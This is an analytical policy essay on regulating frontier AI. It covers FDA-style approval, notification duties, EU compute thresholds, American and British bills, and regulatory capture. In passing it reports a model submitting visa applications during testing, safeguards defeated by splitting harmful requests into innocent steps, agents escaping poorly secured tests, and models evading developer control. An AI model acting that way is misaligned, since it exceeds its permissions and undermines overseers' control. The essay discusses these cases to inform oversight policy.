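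### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an FDA-like system for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) developed the FDA-like approach in more detail, based on 20 expert interviews and a literature review. It drew mainly on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices and concluded that foundation models were at least as complex as those devices and more novel. It repeated the institute's call for notice of large training runs and added that developers should have to prove a model safe before putting it on the market.

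Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the conditions that make this work for drugs. Officials can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Developers and their customers keep modifying models, so officials may learn little about the next version from an incident with the current one. A thief could also misuse a model that was never released, whereas a failed drug can stay on a shelf without harming anyone. Models are also easier to hide than drug trials, which need hospitals, patients and doctors.

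Carpenter and Ezell's greatest concern, along with enforcement, is the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk from AI. Drug regulators know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can measure how often each one happens. AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. They compare this kind of testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

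One answer is that drugs were poorly understood too, until the law required evidence. This is a good argument for making developers test their models and report the results, but a weaker one for a veto, because officials still have to decide what result is good enough. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the FDA's standards depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research made partly outside the agency. If a regulator had to approve models before comparable advances in AI testing, it might block nearly every model, or approve models that had passed a poor test.

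The AI Now Institute suggests applying FDA-style rules mainly to finished products. A medical regulator could compare a diagnostic tool built on Dunlin with doctors' confirmed diagnoses, even if nobody could prove that Dunlin was safe for every purpose. Dunlin's developer would at least have to document the model, including its training data. This is probably the most practical use of FDA-style rules, but it wouldn't catch a criminal who used Dunlin directly to plan a cyberattack.

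No laboratory test can show whether a merger will raise prices, but merger officials have learned to make reasonable predictions from company documents and market data. AI officials could similarly ask for a developer's internal test logs and its safety staff's objections. They would have less evidence, though, because merger officials can study prices in similar markets, while the worst AI harms may have no precedent.

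Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, reject the idea altogether as a "recipe for technological stagnation". The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could favour large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles are permanent. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators might detect them, and the cost may keep the number of developers manageable. They also doubt that countries will inevitably compete to have the weakest rules, since Europe's drug standards, once laxer than America's, later moved towards them. Officials could use lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, to learn what they need to know before they consider requiring approval. American drug law similarly began without giving regulators a veto over most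 medicines. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm could happen while officials are still learning.

A rule like the FDA's 30-day notice before human trials could reduce that danger without requiring officials to certify any model as safe. A developer would submit its test results and could release the model after 30 days unless the authority identified a specific, serious danger. But officials could gradually turn this power into an informal licence, as happened with China's filings. To prevent this, a legislature could borrow from merger law and require the authority to persuade a court within a few weeks to block the release. Officials would then bear the burden of proof, so the law would have to require developers to run the tests. Otherwise, the authority would often have as little evidence as the EPA did.

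## How does what regulators are told become rules?

Before a legislature can let an AI authority delay a release, it has to decide what evidence developers must submit and which dangers justify a delay. If it decides early, it may write mistakes into law, such as a required test that stops predicting danger within a year. But people may be hurt while it waits for better evidence. Singer and colleagues think a law like California's SB 53 eases this problem, because developers' disclosures give lawmakers evidence for later rules, including federal ones.

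It is sensible to adopt a reporting duty early because mistakes in it are easy to fix. Deleting a useless question from a form is much easier than undoing a law that made every developer adopt the wrong safeguard. But reports help with later rules only if somebody uses them to write or change one. There appears to be no documented case of a government changing a rule because of something in a notice about a general-purpose model.

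### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues compare two ways of writing a requirement. A principle might require frontier systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule might specify the exact procedure for testing them. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording rather than the purpose. Principles adapt better to change, but companies can't be sure what will satisfy them, and officials need more skill to enforce them.

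Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As good practices emerged and officials became more skilled, more of the requirements would become specific. This demanding regime would apply only to the few companies at the frontier.

Some requirements could be specific from the start. Governments can already list the facts that developers must report on a notification form, and they can copy established software schemes that reward outsiders for reporting ordinary security flaws. A requirement to prevent misuse should instead set a goal, such as how well a model must resist attempts to defeat its safeguards, because the best techniques for preventing misuse keep changing.

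In making this argument, Schuett and colleagues assume that AI's dangers are poorly understood and safety practices are immature. They assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have commercial incentives that don't match the public interest. They also assume that officials know less than developers and find it easier to judge a company's precautions than to design them, and that the companies are rich enough to cope with some legal uncertainty. They accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

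Most of the assumptions still look right in December 2026, but California has adopted only part of the plan. It lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, without much of the close oversight that was supposed to come with this freedom. *From Principles to Rules* even suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The assumption about uncertainty also leaves out customers. When the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June, companies that relied on them lost access too.

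American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by the government's own experts, which regulators later modified using a more principle-based approach. Schuett and colleagues think this order could suit AI if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the leading companies could improve them as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a main goal. In 2024 they judged that these conditions didn't hold.

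### From a principle to a specific test

Suppose a law begins by requiring developers to keep the risk of cyberattacks acceptably low. In the first year, as in the earlier example, officials discover that splitting a request into innocent-looking steps defeats the safeguards of Plover, made by the hypothetical developer Lanner, and of two rival models. They publish guidance saying they expect developers to test for this weakness, though Lanner may use another method if it can justify the choice.

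By the second year, all three companies run such tests, and officials can compare the results with incident reports to see which versions predict real attacks. In the third year, officials make the best version compulsory and specify how to count refusals. They keep the original principle in force, so Lanner can't excuse an obvious new danger by saying it passed the test.

If developers know exactly which requests officials will try, they can train their models to refuse those and little else. So the rule should specify what the test has to measure but let officials keep the requests secret and replace them. Three years is also a long time in this field, so officials should be able to skip the guidance stage when a danger is serious and a reliable test already exists.

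### Changing the compute threshold

The EU can update its definition of a systemic-risk model without rewriting the AI Act. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission can change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under a power granted by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three.

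Suppose the Commission has received 60 notices and has matched each one with the test results in the developer's later model report.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models notified | Models with a specified dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 × 10^25 | 30 | 1 |
| 3–10 × 10^25 | 20 | 5 |
| Above 10^26 | 10 | 8 |

If the Commission raised the threshold to 3 × 10^25, the rules would cover half as many models and miss only one of the 14 dangerous ones. At the American figure of 10^26, they would miss six, or 43%. These counts would be much better evidence than legislators had when they chose the original threshold.

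The Commission couldn't use the same files to decide whether to *lower* the threshold, since developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold. An authority that relied only on notices would therefore see many harmless models it could stop covering, but none of the dangerous models below the threshold. To correct this bias, officials need incident reports and their own tests of smaller models, such as Knot, the distilled model from an earlier example.

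The evidence also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023, an ability that first appeared at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need only 1.5 × 10^25 eight months later. If the Commission took that long to turn its analysis into law, the new threshold would be twice as high as it should be when it took effect. Officials should therefore base a new threshold on the compute they expect an ability to need when the threshold starts to apply.

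Notices have not yet changed the EU's threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP. California will review its definitions every year from January 2027, but it will do so without a list of models and their compute.

### Revising guidance and codes

Officials can change guidance faster than law. For instance, the Commission could use its guidelines to ask developers to state in their notices whether they plan to publish a model's weights, though it might need new legislation to require an answer. Courts also don't have to follow guidelines, as the argument over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack shows.

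The code of practice has a different weakness, which is that companies choose whether to sign it. If the Commission learns from their model reports that the code is too lenient, it will have to persuade the same companies to accept a stricter one. A company that dislikes the new version can refuse to sign, as Meta did with the first, and the Commission's main response would be to ask that company more questions.

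Notices can't have influenced the original guidelines or code, because the Commission published both in July 2025, before the notification duty took effect. The Commission hasn't publicly attributed any later revision to a notice. Notices may still have had some influence, since officials who change their guidance because of a confidential report can't easily explain why. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the officials had a good reason.

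A short public explanation would solve much of this. An authority could say that safeguards at three of the five developers it examined failed when a harmful request was split into smaller ones, and that it was changing its guidance as a result. This wouldn't identify the companies or give enough detail to help an attacker. Lawmakers could see that the notices had changed the guidance, and other developers would learn about a weakness they might share.

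### What has moved lawmakers so far

Incidents have influenced governments more visibly than notices have. The clearest case is the White House's order of October 2026, which announced a new reporting duty after Anthropic disclosed something the government hadn't known, that one of its models had submitted visa applications during testing. Anthropic was reporting a specific failure rather than giving notice of a model.

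The White House has continued to make demands of this kind without waiting for Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, the White House's AI task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. An order like this can respond to new evidence within weeks, but it can be revoked just as quickly, as the 2023 reporting order was.

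In Britain, reports and expert advice have changed the government's position, but not yet the law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the country's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by the member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026). If Burnham's figure is right, November's total was more than six times the earlier monthly average. Victims getting better at recognising AI's role may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

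Burnham also quoted a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, although the institute was highly uncertain. He attributed the timing of his statement to the institute and to private conversations with leading developers.

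Burnham then proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Transparency would include rapid incident reports, and verification might involve experts working inside AI companies. In its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The principles don't specify when a developer would have to notify anyone about a new model.

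This is a fairly good example of evidence reaching a head of government quickly. But most of that evidence came from victims, public testers and voluntary conversations. If developers had been required to send notices, ministers could have learned how many companies were using AI to build new models, instead of relying on the companies that chose to talk.

### The American proposals

The American proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who would test a model and who could stop it. A June House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was an early attempt at bipartisan compromise. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within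 hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A three-year freeze on state law would make the timing problem worse. If it stopped California from revising its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then by the end of the freeze a developer could match the abilities of a model trained at the threshold today with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Congress would also lose the chance to compare how different state rules worked. However, developers would have only one set of rules to follow, which is a benefit if the federal rules are good.

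By September, three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

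*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that those talks had stalled and that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

Anthropic had its own draft, which Politico obtained in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department would then need a federal court order to stop the model, and to get one it would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

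By early December, members of Congress had produced three more bills: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call the first two the strongest and most comprehensive so far. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Only MONITOR would create a full licensing scheme, requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

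| Proposal | What it would require before release | What the authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Design aimed at preventing catastrophic risks; testing still in dispute | Block certain unsafe models; the company could go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic assessments by registered evaluators | Ask a judge to suspend release or use |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Disclosure of how a company uses AI to develop new models | Examine AI's role in development |
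| SAFE and FRONTIER bills | Evaluations set up by a new regulator | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR bill | Approval by the government | Refuse approval |
| British committee's report | Evidence of safety, with legal access for testers | Restrict or halt deployment |

### The timing of evidence and the burden of proof

The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft differ in who would have to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could block Plover, and Lanner would have to sue to release it. Under Anthropic's, Plover would stay available until the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. Lanner might lose weeks of sales under the Senate draft if Plover turned out to be harmless. Under Anthropic's draft, people could misuse a dangerous model while lawyers prepared their arguments.

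American chemical regulation shows a weakness of the second approach. The Environmental Protection Agency restricted very few chemicals when it had to prove the risk itself. Anthropic's draft would require an imminent risk, which would be hard to show for a model that could help make a biological weapon but that nobody is known to have used to make one.

The reporting deadline adds to the problem. Suppose an evaluator discovers on 5 September that Plover can carry out a serious cyberattack but doesn't finish the assessment until 30 September, and so has until 3 October to tell the department. If Lanner releases Plover on 1 October, officials may learn of the danger two days later. A better rule would require evaluators to report a serious finding within 72 hours of making it and finish the rest of the assessment afterwards.

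The assessments would also be periodic, so one might not coincide with a release. Under every proposal in the table, a short notice of planned releases would let officials and evaluators schedule an assessment in time. Without notice, officials might not learn that a model exists until it is on sale, when even the strongest power to block a release would be of little use.

### Reporting AI's role in building AI

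*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would give the US government more information about AI's role in developing new models. Britain's AI Security Institute expressed concern about this use of AI in its letter to Burnham.

Training compute is a poor measure of that activity. Lanner could use an existing model to design better training methods, then build a much more capable successor with no more compute. The successor's notice would look almost identical to the previous one. Officials would learn more if Lanner also reported which research tasks its models did without supervision, what systems they could change, and who checked the results.

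The share of code that AI writes would be the easiest figure to collect, but it could mislead officials about how much AI speeds up research. If that share rose from 60% to 95% in a year, Lanner's research might have become twice as fast or hardly any faster. Officials could ask Lanner to estimate how long several standard projects take with and without AI. The estimates would be rough, but if they changed steadily over several reports, lawmakers could use them to judge whether their timetable for new rules was still realistic.

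### The British committee's ten gaps

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, published a wider set of recommendations on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several closely match the subjects of a notice: evidence of safety before release, controls on training and internal deployment, and compulsory incident reports. The committee also wants the law to cover access to models, independent checks on safety claims, and the power to restrict or halt deployment.

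Britain already has unusual expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. But the institute isn't a regulator, and it depends on developers' goodwill for access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

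The committee suggests combining targeted rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, legal rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it doesn't think a single law would be enough. The general duty resembles the approach in *From Principles to Rules* in that it could cover dangers that no specific rule covers yet. The committee also calls for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", the publication of weights that nobody can recall.

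Britain's main difficulty is that most leading developers are American or Chinese. A notice tied to British sales would give Britain little control over a foreign company that posted a model's weights online. This is one reason the committee is interested in a convention, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### Licensing by degrees

Some critics fear that notification will turn into licensing. An authority that receives notices may start asking questions, then expect answers before release, and finally treat a release without its agreement as defiance. China's filing system developed roughly this way. Hashim and colleagues think the US MONITOR bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

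The American case also shows that avoiding a notification law doesn't prevent this. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's new models, although no federal law required notice of them. A government determined to control releases can usually find a power to do it. Developers may be safer under a law that specifies exactly what officials can do with a notice.

Such a law could set a fixed waiting period, as merger law does, so that officials couldn't delay a release by leaving a file open. The authority could also publish the number of releases that developers postponed after it contacted them. If that number kept rising while formal orders stayed at zero, lawmakers would know that notification was becoming an informal licensing system.

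Legislators might eventually want licensing, and the notices might give them good reasons for it. If so, they should vote for it openly, with published criteria and a right of appeal. Congress did something similar in 2016 when it required a formal decision on every new chemical. The objection is strongest against officials who turn notification into licensing without asking a legislature.

### Developers' influence on the rules

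Developers know most about AI, so they will influence any rule that depends on technical detail. *From Principles to Rules* calls for regulators and developers to collaborate but warns of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee recommended better governance and transparency in Britain's technology department and AI institute in 2024 because of this risk. The committee had noticed that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that would favour them.

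Personal connections can have a similar effect. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, was appointed to a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. An authority that holds rivals' confidential notices would face the same question whenever a senior official left to work for a developer.

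Anthropic's draft bill shows how a company can influence rules through their definitions. A company that helps choose the listed dangers, the threshold for deaths and the word "imminent" also helps decide when the government can stop its products. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations.

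Lawmakers should still consider developers' proposals. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, and companies may be the first to notice that a definition doesn't work. Lawmakers can publish each company's suggested wording and ask independent experts what it would leave out. They could also apply each proposed definition to past incidents. If a definition would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, its supporters should have to explain why.

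The authority could also choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers, which would remove much of the incentive to please a particular client. Evaluators need some freedom to publish as well. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be necessary for security, so an independent official should see the full text and decide whether each is justified.

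### Reports in place of action

A government can also use notification to look active while avoiding harder decisions. Ministers can answer every new incident by saying they are gathering evidence, and developers can point to the reports they have filed. The evidence will never be complete, because companies will start selling new models before officials understand the current ones.

A fixed review date makes this harder. The law could require the authority to recommend each year whether to keep, change or drop each threshold and question on the form, and require the responsible minister to reply within three months. The duty to notify should continue during the review. If it expired automatically, a legislature that was too busy or divided to renew it would lose its information just when it was deciding what to do.

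Public summaries would let outsiders judge the recommendations. A summary could give the number of notices, the most common weaknesses, the differences between official and company test results, and the changes officials made in response. It shouldn't come only from the authority, which has an interest in making its work look useful. An independent auditor could compare the summary with a random sample of the confidential notices.

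Lawmakers shouldn't postpone every rule until the first review. They already know that nobody can recall published weights and that agents can escape from poorly secured tests. They can require precautions against those dangers now and use notices to decide how to improve the precautions. For dangers they understand less well, they could agree in advance what evidence would lead them to act. For example, a law could require testing once two independent demonstrations had shown a specified biological ability, so officials wouldn't have to begin the political argument from scratch.
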